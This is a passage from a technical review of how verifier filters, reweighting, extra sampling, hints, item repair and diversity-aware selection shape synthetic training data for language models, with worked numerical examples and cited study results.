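A low acceptance rate may be justified. An and colleagues suggest that the problems their filter removed were ambiguous or noisy, but checking this requires reading a sample of the rejected examples, not just counting them.

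Suppose that in one group the filter rejects $R$ examples, of which a share $s$ are sound, and keeps $K$ examples, of which a share $c$ are sound. The false-rejection rate for that group is

$$r=\frac{Rs}{Rs+Kc}$$

If 20% of the rejected responses and all of the kept ones were sound in the earlier example with 1,000 responses, the filter removed 64% of the sound hard responses but only 2% of the sound easy ones (10 of 460). The overall rate was 17%, which does not represent either group.

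*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a check of both accepted and rejected cases. People judged 200 cases without seeing the verifier's decisions. The verifier had wrongly rejected two, a false-rejection rate of 2.0% of the valid cases. Its few errors mostly involved numerical tolerance and the equivalence of geometric results. If only ten of the valid cases had involved these issues, and both false rejections were among them, the false-rejection rate for that group would be 20%.

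Estimating rates by group requires enough examples from each group. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) is a good model. The researchers fixed the verifier's settings before looking at any human labels, then drew 100 responses from each of six subjects. For each faulty response, the annotator recorded the location and type of the first error, and a third person settled disagreements. Smaller samples give much weaker assurance. If a developer checks 30 rejections from a group and all were correct, up to about 10% of the responses rejected from that group could still be sound.

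A second judge can help reviewers choose which items to check. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 claims that a verifier had accepted. The error rate was 27.3% among claims a second judge disputed and 2.2% among randomly chosen ones. Weighting the two groups by their actual size gave an overall rate of 3.2%. That review covered only accepted claims, but the same design should work for rejections if reviewers sample heavily from those a second judge would have accepted and then weight the results by group size.

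A language model can also recheck far more rejections than people can. But the audit of 226,000 rejected responses in *TinyV*, mentioned earlier, covered only responses that had passed a format check, so it could not find sound answers discarded for their formatting. The rechecking model will also make mistakes. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that high agreement between a judge and people doesn't make the judge's scores safe to analyze directly. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of a false finding was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

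Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. For an average, the simplest version is

$$\text{estimate}=\bar{J}_{\text{all}}+(\bar{H}_{\text{sample}}-\bar{J}_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\bar{J}$ is the average of the judge's labels and $\bar{H}$ the average of the human ones. Suppose a judge rechecks 2,000 rejected hard responses and calls 30% of them sound. In a random sample of 100, it calls 32% sound, but people call only 20% sound. The corrected estimate is 30% − 12%, or 18%. The judge's bias may differ between easy and hard responses, so the developer should calculate the correction separately for each group.

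For mathematical answers, a developer can identify some wrongful rejections without human labels. Xin rewrote known answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection had to be an error. One widely used checker rejected 37.2% of answers with small changes in spacing or punctuation, such as an added period, and 0.0% of fractions that were not in lowest terms. These rates show which forms of answer are at risk of wrongful rejection, but they don't predict how much real data a filter would lose, because models don't produce the variants equally often.

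*VerifierBench* includes verifiers that reject everything. An overall rejection rate would not distinguish these from errors spread thinly across the dataset, so rejections also need to be counted by task.

### Weighting the kept examples

Once a developer knows the acceptance rates, inverse-probability weighting can correct some of the shift. Each kept example gets a weight of $1/a(x)$, so an example from a group that the filter accepts 10% of the time counts as ten. The weights cancel the effect of the filter on any average:

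$$\frac{E_{\text{kept}}[f/a]}{E_{\text{kept}}[1/a]}=\frac{E[f]/E[a]}{1/E[a]}=E[f]$$

In training, the developer multiplies each example's loss by its weight.

The cost is that a few examples carry much of the weight. Suppose the kept data contain 90 easy examples, accepted at a rate of 90%, and 10 hard ones, accepted at a rate of 10%. The weights are 1.11 and 10, so each group has a total weight of 100, which restores the original balance. If the examples are independent and equally variable, with variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has a variance of $\sigma^2\sum w^2/(\sum w)^2$. An ordinary average of $n$ examples has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

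$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{200^2}{90\times1.11^2+10\times10^2}=\frac{40{,}000}{1{,}111}=36$$

The 100 weighted examples therefore give an average only as precise as 36 equally weighted ones would. A wrong answer in one of the ten hard examples counts for more, because it receives 5% of the total training weight instead of 1%. The weights are also uncertain, because 10 acceptances out of 100 are compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 5.5% to 17%, and so with weights from about 6 to 18.

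A developer can limit these problems by capping the weights. With a cap of 5, the effective sample size rises to 62, but the hard examples make up a third of the weighted data instead of half.

Weighting accepted examples by the inverse of their group's acceptance rate can't restore a group whose rate is zero, because $1/0$ is undefined. Broad groups can hide this loss. Suppose half of the hard problems have an acceptance rate of 20% and the other half have a rate of zero. The combined rate is 10%, so a weight of 10 restores the correct total for hard problems, but all of that weight goes to the first half.

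Reweighting can't correct a group whose kept examples are atypical. If hard responses averaged 1,000 tokens before filtering and the surviving ones average 300, giving each survivor ten times the weight still leaves the average at 300. The method assumes that acceptance within a group is unrelated to anything else that matters. Finer groups make this assumption more plausible but leave fewer examples in each.

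The developer also has to decide which mix to restore. Weighting by the inverse of raw acceptance rates restores the generator's mix, even if some groups had low rates because they were mostly faulty. A garbled prompt that passed a filter with a 1% acceptance rate would get a weight of 100. Weighting by $1/(1-r)$ instead, where $r$ is the false-rejection rate from the audit, corrects only for sound examples that the filter discarded. In the 1,000-response example, this gives hard responses a weight of 2.8 instead of 10, and their share of the data rises from 10% to 23% instead of 50%. The larger weight is right if the developer wants half of the training data to be hard, but most of that increase would compensate for the generator's failures rather than the filter's mistakes.

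## Ways to keep hard examples

Weighting can only increase the influence of hard examples that have already passed the filter. To get more hard examples, a developer has to change how the pipeline generates data. Developers have tried sampling hard prompts more often, giving the model hints, repairing rejected examples and writing new prompts that resemble the hard ones. These methods all require more resources than filtering alone, and all of them depend to some extent on an answer the developer trusts.

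### Sampling until enough responses are correct

In 2024, Tong and colleagues proposed fixing the number of correct responses per prompt instead of the number of attempts. They measure difficulty by the fail rate, which is one minus the pass rate $p$:

$$\text{fail rate}=\frac{\text{wrong responses}}{\text{all responses}}=1-p$$

DART-Math tests two targets for the number of correct responses to collect per prompt. Under Uniform, the model attempts each prompt until it has 40 correct responses. Under Prop2Diff, the target is proportional to the prompt's fail rate and reaches 192 for the hardest prompts. Prop2Diff also keeps at least one response per prompt where possible, so that easy prompts don't disappear from the data. Both schemes stop sampling a prompt after a maximum number of attempts.

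One correct response takes $1/p$ attempts on average, which is 10 at a pass rate of 0.1 and 100 at 0.01. The targets multiply this cost:

| Pass rate | Attempts per correct response | Attempts for Uniform | Prop2Diff target | Attempts for Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 44 | 19 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 400 | 173 | 1,728 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4,000 | 190 | 19,008 |

If the maximum is 2,048 attempts, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 will yield about 20 correct responses instead of 40. The maximum therefore brings back some of the original bias against the hardest prompts.

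With that maximum, over 90% of prompts reached the Uniform target, and a dataset of 585,000 examples took about 5 million attempts. Prop2Diff needed a maximum of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million attempts for the same share of prompts to reach their targets. The team actually generated about 150 million responses, which took roughly 160 days of computing on a single Nvidia A100 chip, and more than 95% of prompts reached their targets. They suggest that stopping at 85% or 90% of prompts might work nearly as well with much less computing.

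The extra attempts recovered most of the lost problems. Ordinary rejection sampling with the same generator found a correct response for 62.9% of Level 5 MATH problems, compared with 99.1% for the new schemes. Tong and colleagues then trained four models on datasets of about 590,000 examples and averaged their scores on six mathematical benchmarks:

| Base model | Equal attempts | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
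|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The datasets were the same size, so the gains come from the mix of examples. The gains were largest on difficult benchmarks. Prop2Diff raised Llama 3 8B's MATH score by 6.9 points, but it lowered every model's score on the easier GSM8K, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The two stronger base models gained only about a point on average. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what they could from the prompts. If so, current models would need new prompts more than new responses to old ones.

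Guaranteeing one correct response for every hard prompt is not enough. Adding this guarantee to ordinary rejection sampling barely changed MATH accuracy. Easy prompts needed far fewer responses than hard ones. In small Prop2Diff datasets, guaranteeing one response per prompt raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points.

Extra sampling of hard prompts also increases the damage from a verifier's mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and 1% of wrong ones, and the model answers half of the prompts correctly 90% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. If every prompt gets the same number of attempts, only 1.2% of the kept responses are wrong, because few of them come from the hard prompts. If every prompt is sampled until it has the same number of kept responses, 25% are wrong. A prompt with a wrong reference answer is worse, because it looks very hard and Prop2Diff may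 collect up to 192 responses that reproduce the error.

### Giving the model the answer

If a model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, giving it a hint takes much less compute than sampling more attempts. The simplest hint is the known answer. Ding and colleagues trace this idea to STaR, a 2022 method by Zelikman and colleagues, in which the model works backward from the answer to an explanation.

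Ding and colleagues gave a model eight ordinary attempts at each problem. If fewer than half succeeded, the model got up to eight more attempts with one of four hints:

- the final answer
- the full reference solution
- feedback on its failed attempt from a stronger model that had seen the reference solution
- the opening steps of the reference solution, with more steps revealed after repeated failures

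The results for Llama 3 8B are below. The last two columns are average scores on three datasets that the model trained on and three that it didn't.

| Extra help on hard problems | Total attempts | Problems solved | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9 | 39.1 |
| Up to 128 attempts, no hint | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Final answer | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7 | 40.2 |
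| Full solution | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1 | 41.1 |
| Feedback | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| Opening steps | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6 | 41.3 |

Hints gave better scores than brute-force sampling with about a quarter of the attempts, although these counts leave out the stronger model's feedback. The hint that recovered the most problems did not produce the best training data. Showing the model the opening steps of a solution recovered the fewest problems of the four hints, but gave the highest score on familiar datasets for three of the four models tested, probably because the model still had to finish the solution itself. When given the full solution, the model tended to skip steps, which Ding and colleagues call "hint short-cutting".

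A model given the answer as a hint may also write a solution whose reasoning does not support that answer. Suppose the question is how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3, 19 multiples of 5, and 6 multiples of both, so the answer is 46. A model that does not subtract the overlap will answer 52. If it is given 46 as a hint, it may add 33 and 19, subtract 6 without explaining why, and pass the check. Training on this solution would teach the model to make unexplained corrections.

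An answer check is much less informative once the answer is in the prompt. For example, if 10% of a model's unaided attempts reached the right answer by sound reasoning, and 2% of the unsound attempts reached it by luck, about 85% of the attempts that passed would be sound. If seeing the answer raised the share of sound attempts to 30% but also let 95% of the unsound ones end with the right answer, nearly all the attempts would pass, and only 31% of those would be sound. The 98.5% solve rate with the final answer as a hint is therefore weak evidence of how many problems the model could explain.

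Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their check can let through bad reasoning. The harm may be limited, since *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* found that training on incorrect solutions worked nearly as well as training on correct ones. But those incorrect solutions came from genuine attempts to solve the problems, and training on reasoning that another model wrote to fit a known answer might have a different effect.

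### Hints inside a failed attempt

Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, give help only where an attempt gets stuck. A model called the demonstrator writes the solution, and a stronger model, the tutor, has a solution written by a person. A smaller student model later trains on the results. The procedure, SPLICE, works as follows:

1. The tutor divides the reference solution into steps, and the demonstrator attempts the problem.
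2. The tutor checks the demonstrator's final write-up several times and accepts it only if every check passes.
3. If the write-up fails, the tutor counts its correct steps. The hint level, which runs from 0 to 4, falls by one if the count is a new best and rises by one otherwise.
4. The program deletes everything after the last useful paragraph of reasoning, adds a hint in the demonstrator's own style, and lets the demonstrator continue.

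A level 0 hint only names the next goal. Level 2 gives a method, and level 4 carries out the step that the demonstrator can't do. Reasoning models often ignore text inserted into their reasoning, so for the first 200 tokens after a hint, the program stops the demonstrator from ending its reasoning or using words such as "Wait" and "Actually", which often come before a change of direction.

The team ran SPLICE on 2,500 competition problems, and the tutor accepted solutions to 2,130 of them. The demonstrator had solved 768 without help and 1,362 with hints. The problems that needed hints weren't necessarily beyond its ability, because the team counted only one unaided attempt at each. The student then trained on different sets of solutions. The proof columns cover 1,440 attempts, each scored from 0 to 7:

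| Training data | Solutions | AIME accuracy | Average proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided attempts | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Correct unaided attempts | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| All accepted SPLICE solutions | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| Without damaged solutions | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| Also without excessive hints | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

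Training on the solutions left after removing the damaged ones scored about 4 points higher on AIME than training on all unaided attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 6.9 points. Dataset size can't explain the gain, because the unaided set was larger. The comparison with correct unaided attempts is less convincing, because that set had fewer than half as many solutions and came from a single attempt per problem. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hints work better than sampling each problem fifty times.

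Training on some of the hinted solutions made the student more likely to repeat itself. In 238 of the hinted solutions, the demonstrator had received hints at the highest level without making verified progress. After the team removed such solutions from the training data, the student finished 927 proof attempts normally, up from 820. A developer should therefore record how much help each solution needed and consider dropping those that needed the most.

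Hints also make text less predictable. Under the model the demonstrator was built from, median perplexity was about 1.28 for ordinary solutions and 1.46 for hinted ones. A strict upper limit on perplexity later in the pipeline would remove many of the hard examples that the hints had helped keep.

SPLICE reduces the risk of rationalization by revealing as little of the solution as possible, but doesn't eliminate that risk. The final check covers only the write-up, so bad reasoning can pass if the write-up is good. The method also needs a reference solution for every problem and a tutor stronger than the demonstrator. Mahdavi and colleagues have not tested how weak the tutor can be before the method stops working.

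### Telling hard examples from broken ones

When every attempt at an example fails, the example may be hard, or it may be broken, with a wrong label, contradictory premises or missing information. More attempts can separate the two only if the model has a reasonable chance of solving the hard ones. Suppose 10% of prompts are broken and never pass, and all the sound ones have the same pass rate. The table shows the probability that a prompt is broken after every attempt has failed:

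| Failed attempts | Sound prompts pass 10% of the time | Sound prompts pass 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 10% |
| 16 | 37% | 12% |
| 64 | 99% | 17% |

If sound prompts pass 10% of the time, 64 failures are nearly conclusive evidence that a prompt is flawed, but if they pass only 1% of the time, the failures are very little evidence and the developer needs another source.

*ZenGen* (2026), which describes how to train models to reason about social situations, uses a stronger model to check hard examples. Its FLARE pipeline generates short stories with multiple-choice questions, and the model in training attempts each question several times. Questions it always answers correctly are considered too easy. For the rest, the stronger model checks whether the story and question lead to a consistent answer. Items that pass stay in the dataset, even if the model in training never solved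 them. *SlimSearcher*, by contrast, drops every query on which all four attempts fail.

FLARE also repairs items instead of simply deleting them. The teacher classifies each defective item as mislabeled, ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and the pipeline tries to fix the fault. The pipeline also tries to fix items that are too easy or can be answered with a shortcut. To find shortcuts, it removes the story, the question or the options and tests the model again. If the model can still answer without the story, for example, the item doesn't test whether the model understood the story. Repaired items go through the same checks, up to a fixed number of times.

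The reliability of the teacher's check depends on the teacher's ability. Suppose the model fails every attempt at 1,000 items, of which 400 are hard and 600 are broken. If the teacher approves 80% of the hard items and 10% of the broken ones, 380 items remain and 16% of them are broken. If the hard items are difficult for the teacher too, and it approves only 20% of them, the pipeline loses 320 of the 400 hard items, and 43% of the 140 items it keeps are broken.

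Later stages can also remove the rescued items. *ZenGen* keeps a teacher's written reasoning only if its answer matches the label, which removes items the teacher can't solve. The first stage of reinforcement learning uses only checkable items with both correct and incorrect responses, which also excludes items the model always fails. The trained models did better than their base models on tests of social reasoning, but that comparison covers the entire training method and can't show how much the filter contributed.

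### Writing new questions around hard ones

Another approach largely avoids the need to decide whether a hard question is broken. Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S³-R1*, trained an agent to answer questions by searching for and combining facts from several documents. After an initial round of training, the agent attempted every training question five times. Each answer got an F1 score between 0 and 1, based on how many words it shared with the correct answer. The researchers then scored each question by

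$$\text{score}=\text{mean F1}-\text{variance of F1}$$

and chose the 10,000 questions with the lowest scores as "anchors". Subtracting the variance makes inconsistent results count as harder. If two answers score 1 and three score 0, the mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.3, so the question's score is 0.1. A question on which every answer scores 0.3 has a lower mean but a higher score, and so counts as easier.

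For each anchor, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the source documents and wrote a different question. It then answered the new question twice, once from those documents and once from 40 documents found by a keyword search. The pipeline kept the question only if the two answers were similar enough. The agent has a harder task, because it can retrieve only five documents per search and search at most five times. A faulty anchor should do limited harm, since the new question has to pass a separate check.

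Adding the new questions raised the share of exactly correct answers from 31.7% to 34.5% on MuSiQue, the dataset that supplied the training questions. On CofCA, which the agent had not trained on, the share rose from 35.8% to 45.5%. The gain on MuSiQue seems to come from its harder questions. With eight attempts allowed, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 40.9% on three-step questions and fell from 53.8% to 52.6% on two-step questions.

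Goel and colleagues also got worse results when they removed the check on new questions or used random anchors instead of hard ones. Training with random anchors became unstable after about 300 steps, so the worse result may be due more to that instability than to the anchors themselves. Training on the new questions alone produced no improvement, which is a reason to add them to the original data rather than replace it.

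The pipeline deliberately keeps questions of intermediate difficulty. If the keyword search doesn't return the necessary documents among its 40 results, a sound question will probably fail the check. The check also, in effect, tests whether two answers from Gemini agree, so a question that Gemini misreads the same way twice will pass.

### Alignment data without an answer key

Borderline requests usually have no reference answer to check whether a rejected example was hard or broken. None of these experiments tested such requests, so their value for alignment data is uncertain. *ZenGen* comes closest because it covers social norms, but most of its training items have a single labeled answer.

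Sampling until enough responses pass could easily make alignment data worse. If every response to the earlier request for a suicidal friend's address breaks a rule, a response can pass only if the judge makes a mistake. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of these responses would accept 40 after about 4,000 attempts, and all 40 would break a rule. When a judge rejects nearly everything, the developer should have a person read the prompt before paying for more attempts.

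Setting a target number of responses can still be useful when the right kind of response is clear. Asking for more responses to the parent's question about cleaning products would not by itself reduce the share of refusals, because the judge would still prefer refusals. The developer would first need to decide that the model should help, then set a separate target for helpful answers.

Hints carry over better if they suggest what to consider without giving the verdict. ThinkSafe's instruction to refuse gives the verdict, as supplying the final answer to a math problem would. The temporary instructions in Anthropic's experiments named only general principles and left the model to apply them. These instructions worked much better than filtering alone, which is the best evidence that hints can improve alignment data, although Anthropic did not apply them specifically to examples that a filter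 had rejected.

FLARE treats ambiguity and missing information as defects, but they may be the reason an alignment example is worth keeping, so repairing alignment data requires a different definition of a defect. Suppose a user asks how to unlock a phone without the passcode. Adding that the phone belongs to the user would make the prompt easy to label, but the example would no longer cover a case where the model may need to ask whose phone it is. Here the developer should leave the prompt unchanged and repair the response.

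Writing variations of a borderline prompt could preserve more of what makes it useful. One version of the phone request could say that the user has forgotten their own passcode, and another that the phone belongs to a former partner. People would find these easier to label than the original, and a model trained on both could learn which fact matters. An automatic agreement check would tend to remove the versions closest to the boundary, so people should label those.

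## Selecting for diversity as well as quality

Extra sampling, hints and new questions put more hard examples into the pool, but the developer still has to choose which to train on. Ranking them by score and keeping the top ones tends to fill the dataset with similar examples, because near-copies of a high-scoring example usually score high too. Diversity-aware selection avoids this by making an example's value depend on what the dataset already contains.

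### Why the top scores look alike

A quality score rates each example on its own. A judge that gives 9.2 to a clear explanation of how to reset a password will give about the same score to a reworded copy, even though the copy adds little to the dataset.

Ranking also turns small differences in topics' average scores into large differences in how many examples of each are kept, and a stricter cutoff makes the dataset narrower. Suppose a pool is split evenly between two topics, with average scores of 8 and 7, and scores on each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The higher-scoring topic then supplies 69% of the top half of the pool, 87% of the top tenth and 95% of the top hundredth.

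The pool of generated examples may be repetitive even before it is ranked. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5-mini for five exam questions at a time, 200 times, without showing it the earlier batches. They converted each question to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They found that 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches nearly duplicated questions from the first 50. For ideas about sustainable packaging, the figure was 4%.

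### Quotas, distances and joint scores

One remedy is to set quotas. The developer sorts the examples into groups, either by a label such as the skill they require or by clustering their embeddings, and limits how many come from each group. *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (Shin, Buriek and colleagues, 2026) used a softer version for problems that combine images and text, making each cluster's share proportional to the square root of its size. Two clusters of 900 and 100 examples would then supply 75% and 25% of the dataset, instead of 90% and 10%. But any quota can force the developer to include bad examples from a group that has few good ones.

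Greedy selection needs no groups, because it builds the dataset one example at a time. In the k-center version, each new example is the one farthest from its nearest neighbor among those already chosen. *OmniEdu* (2026), which describes models for teaching and learning, reports using this method to cut a reading-comprehension source from 60,180 examples to 5,000. A language model then scored the data, and the team kept examples that scored at least 3 out of 5 on every relevant criterion and at least 4 on the most important ones. Selecting for diversity first saves money because the language model scores fewer examples. But k-center selection favors outliers, and the quality filter may then remove many of them.

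*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) describes a greedy selection rule that goes through examples from the highest quality score to the lowest and skips any whose similarity to one already chosen reaches a fixed threshold.

Joint selection combines quality and diversity in one formula. *M-DaQ* (2025) adapts maximal marginal relevance, a method from information retrieval that ranks documents by their relevance minus their overlap with documents already listed. Replacing relevance with quality gives a rule for choosing training data. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026) discusses a related family of methods called determinantal point processes, which score a whole set at once. In the usual form, the score of two examples with qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$ is

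$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-s^2)$$

A pair of identical examples scores zero, whatever their quality. A pair with qualities of 0.9 and 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.12, while a pair with qualities of 0.9 and 0.6 and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.27.

### Choosing three of five examples

A simple version of maximal marginal relevance chooses the next example $i$ by maximizing

$$q_i-w\max_{j\in S}s_{ij}$$

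where $q_i$ is the example's quality, $S$ is the set already chosen, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between two examples, and $w$ sets how much similarity counts against an example. Suppose a bank wants three of these five customer requests, with made-up scores:

| Request | Quality | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Similarity to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Reset a forgotten password | 0.95 | – | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
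| B. Change a password | 0.93 | 0.90 | – | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| C. Recover a username | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | – | 0.45 |
| D. Close a dead parent's account | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | – |
| E. Garbled text | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Ranking by quality picks A, B and C, which all concern login details. With $w=0.5$, the joint rule also starts with A, because nothing has been chosen yet and A has the highest quality. The values for the second choice are

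- B: 0.93 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.480
- C: 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.475
- D: 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.550
- E: 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.250

D is selected second despite its lower score. B and C are still closer to A than to D, so their values don't change, and B is selected third with a value of 0.480. The final set is A, D and B.

The result depends heavily on the settings:

| Rule | Requests chosen |
|---|---|
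| Joint rule, $w=0.2$ | A, B, C |
| Joint rule, $w=0.5$ | A, D, B |
| Joint rule, $w=1$ | A, D, E |
| Joint rule, $w=1$, minimum quality 0.5 | A, D, C |
| Ranking, skip if similarity is 0.80 or more | A, D, E |
| Ranking, skip if similarity is 0.87 or more | A, C, D |

If a filter penalizes similarity too heavily, it lets in garbled text, which resembles nothing else. A strict similarity threshold has the same effect when the developer insists on a fixed number of examples, because there aren't enough good ones that differ sufficiently from each other. Removing examples below a minimum quality first prevents this.

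Large datasets have the same problem. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) reports that a diversity measure could bring in extremely low-quality text even when the selection also rewarded quality. Giving higher-scored text a better chance of selection from the start reduced this problem. Combining quality with either of two diversity measures produced better models than quality alone, but adding a third measure, which conflicted more with the quality scores, made the models worse.

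### Does a more varied dataset train a better model?

*SPARQ* compares these choices using equal numbers of examples. The researchers defined quality as difficulty, measured by the fail rate, and measured diversity by counting the distinct mathematical skills that a language model had identified in the problems. They excluded problems with a pass rate below 0.1 or above 0.9, which left about 150,000 of the 300,000 generated problems. They kept one correct solution to each and used different rules to draw training sets of about 4,000 to 32,000 examples.

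The joint filter chose a varied set of skills and then favored harder problems within each skill. It did best at nearly every size, although its lead over random selection never exceeded about three percentage points. With 32,000 examples, the trained model scored 45.5% on MATH, within 1.5 points of the best model trained on 500,000.

Diversity mattered more on AIME, whose problems differ more from the training data. With 96 attempts at each problem, the model solved 25% of them after training on the most diverse set and 19% after training on a random one. The joint filter did about as well. The advantage became clear only with 16 or more attempts. AIME sets are also small, so a gap of six points may represent only a few problems.

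Generating more varied problems worked less well than selecting for variety afterwards. In the same study, a method that repeatedly built new problems from hard examples of many different skills produced about 3,000 skill combinations in its training data, compared with 2,000 for plain generation. But the resulting model scored 44% on MATH, compared with 47%, and did worse on AIME. Both methods generated the same number of problems, but plain generation produced usable ones more consistently. The harder problems were also more likely to have faulty answers, and using them as starting points probably produced more faulty problems.

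### Coverage compared with difficulty

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested whether difficulty is a good basis for selection. They used five measures of difficulty: perplexity, the model's confidence in the right answer, how much that confidence varied during training, how much the model's gradients varied, and how much the question helped the model predict the answer. With each measure, they selected the most difficult 1% to 75% of three sets of multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the selected questions. Random selection was consistently competitive and often did best.

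The researchers suspected that the difficult examples covered too little of the original data. To test this, they clustered the examples and compared each subset's distribution over the clusters, $Q$, with that of the full dataset, $P$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

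The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and 0.69 when they don't overlap at all. If a dataset has two clusters of equal size and 90% of the subset comes from one of them, the divergence is 0.10.

Random subsets always had the lowest average divergence. Across selection methods and subset sizes, greater divergence correlated with lower accuracy (correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). Subset size probably explains part of this, because a 75% subset resembles the full dataset more closely than a 1% subset does and also gives the model more to learn from. Pandia and colleagues leave open whether the relationship is causal.

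They then selected for coverage directly, by making as many clusters as they wanted examples and picking one example at random from each. On the multiple-choice datasets, this was about as good as random selection and only occasionally better. That makes sense if a random sample of a fairly uniform dataset already covers it well. A more demanding test used 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture of training data from many domains:

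| Test | All data | Random 5% | Coverage 5% | Random 25% | Coverage 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.2 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 62.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 45.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

Across five subset sizes and three tests, coverage beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three, though most of the differences are small. The programming scores are especially noisy: the score for random selection fell from 36.5 to 31.1 when the subset doubled from 5% to 10%. The advantage on MMLU is the most convincing because it appeared at every size.

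Combining coverage with difficulty by taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster worked no better here than picking one at random, and sometimes worked worse. The joint filter in *SPARQ* succeeded, but the two studies measured difficulty differently. *SPARQ* excluded problems that the model almost never solved and used only solutions that had passed a check. Very high perplexity can indicate garbled text, so choosing the most extreme example from every cluster could collect many errors.

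Coverage in this sense means how closely the selected subset resembles the pool it came from. If an earlier filter removed most of the borderline cases, a subset that covers the remaining data well will lack them too. The developer should therefore measure coverage against the unfiltered data, or against the mix of requests the model is meant to handle.

### Repairing a dataset that quality filters have narrowed

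Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, added a diversity filter because they expected their quality filters to keep too many easy examples. They were training a model to detect claims that a source document doesn't support. The quality filters dropped generated examples with wrong labels and those whose explanations didn't make the model more likely to predict the correct label.

For the diversity filter, the team clustered the examples and took the most central one from each cluster as a probe. They placed each candidate in the prompt as a demonstration and kept it only if it made the correct label more predictable for at least half of the probes. With all the filters, the trained model averaged 86.4 over 12 tasks, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points between tasks. Without the diversity filter, the average was 85.0 and the standard deviation was 6.4. A shortage of data can't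 explain the lower average, because removing a filter leaves more examples.

However, this filter doesn't guarantee that every cluster will be represented. Suppose an example about legal contracts helps with only three of ten probes, the one on contracts and two on related subjects. The filter discards it, even if it is the only good example about contracts. The method favors examples that are useful for many tasks, which may explain the more even results, but it could remove rare and specialized ones.

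He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, selected generated and real data by opposite rules. They repeatedly retrained GPT-2, a small language model, on chest X-ray reports, a quarter of which were real. They kept the 75% of generated reports closest to real ones and favored the half of real reports farthest from the center of the real data. This is sensible because an odd generated report is likely to be an error, while an odd real one may describe a rare finding.

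After four generations of retraining, the model's reports contained 93 distinct words with this selection, compared with 43 when the team mixed in real reports at random. Both figures are a collapse from the thousands in the first model's reports. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because reports from a model trained on no real data contained 62 distinct words, more than with random mixing. The selection barely changed perplexity on real reports, from 8.19 to 8.09, whereas raising the share of real data from a quarter to half reduced it to 6.81.

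Selection helped more in the same team's experiments with X-ray images. When a quarter of the images were real, selection improved image quality by 40%, to a level close to that of an unselected mixture with half real images. The team changed the rules for generated and real data at the same time, so their results don't show how much the preference for unusual real cases contributed.

### When diversity adds nothing

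Shin and colleagues found no benefit from diversity beyond that of filtering for difficulty. They fine-tuned a model that handles images and text, using a fixed training procedure from a competition, and counted a problem as difficult if the model solved it in no more than 8 of 16 attempts. One set of comparisons gave these results:

| Selection | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difficult problems | 46.4% |
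| Limit per embedding cluster | 45.3% |
| No geometry, biology or statistics | 45.3% |
| Difficult problems, without those three topics | 44.4% |

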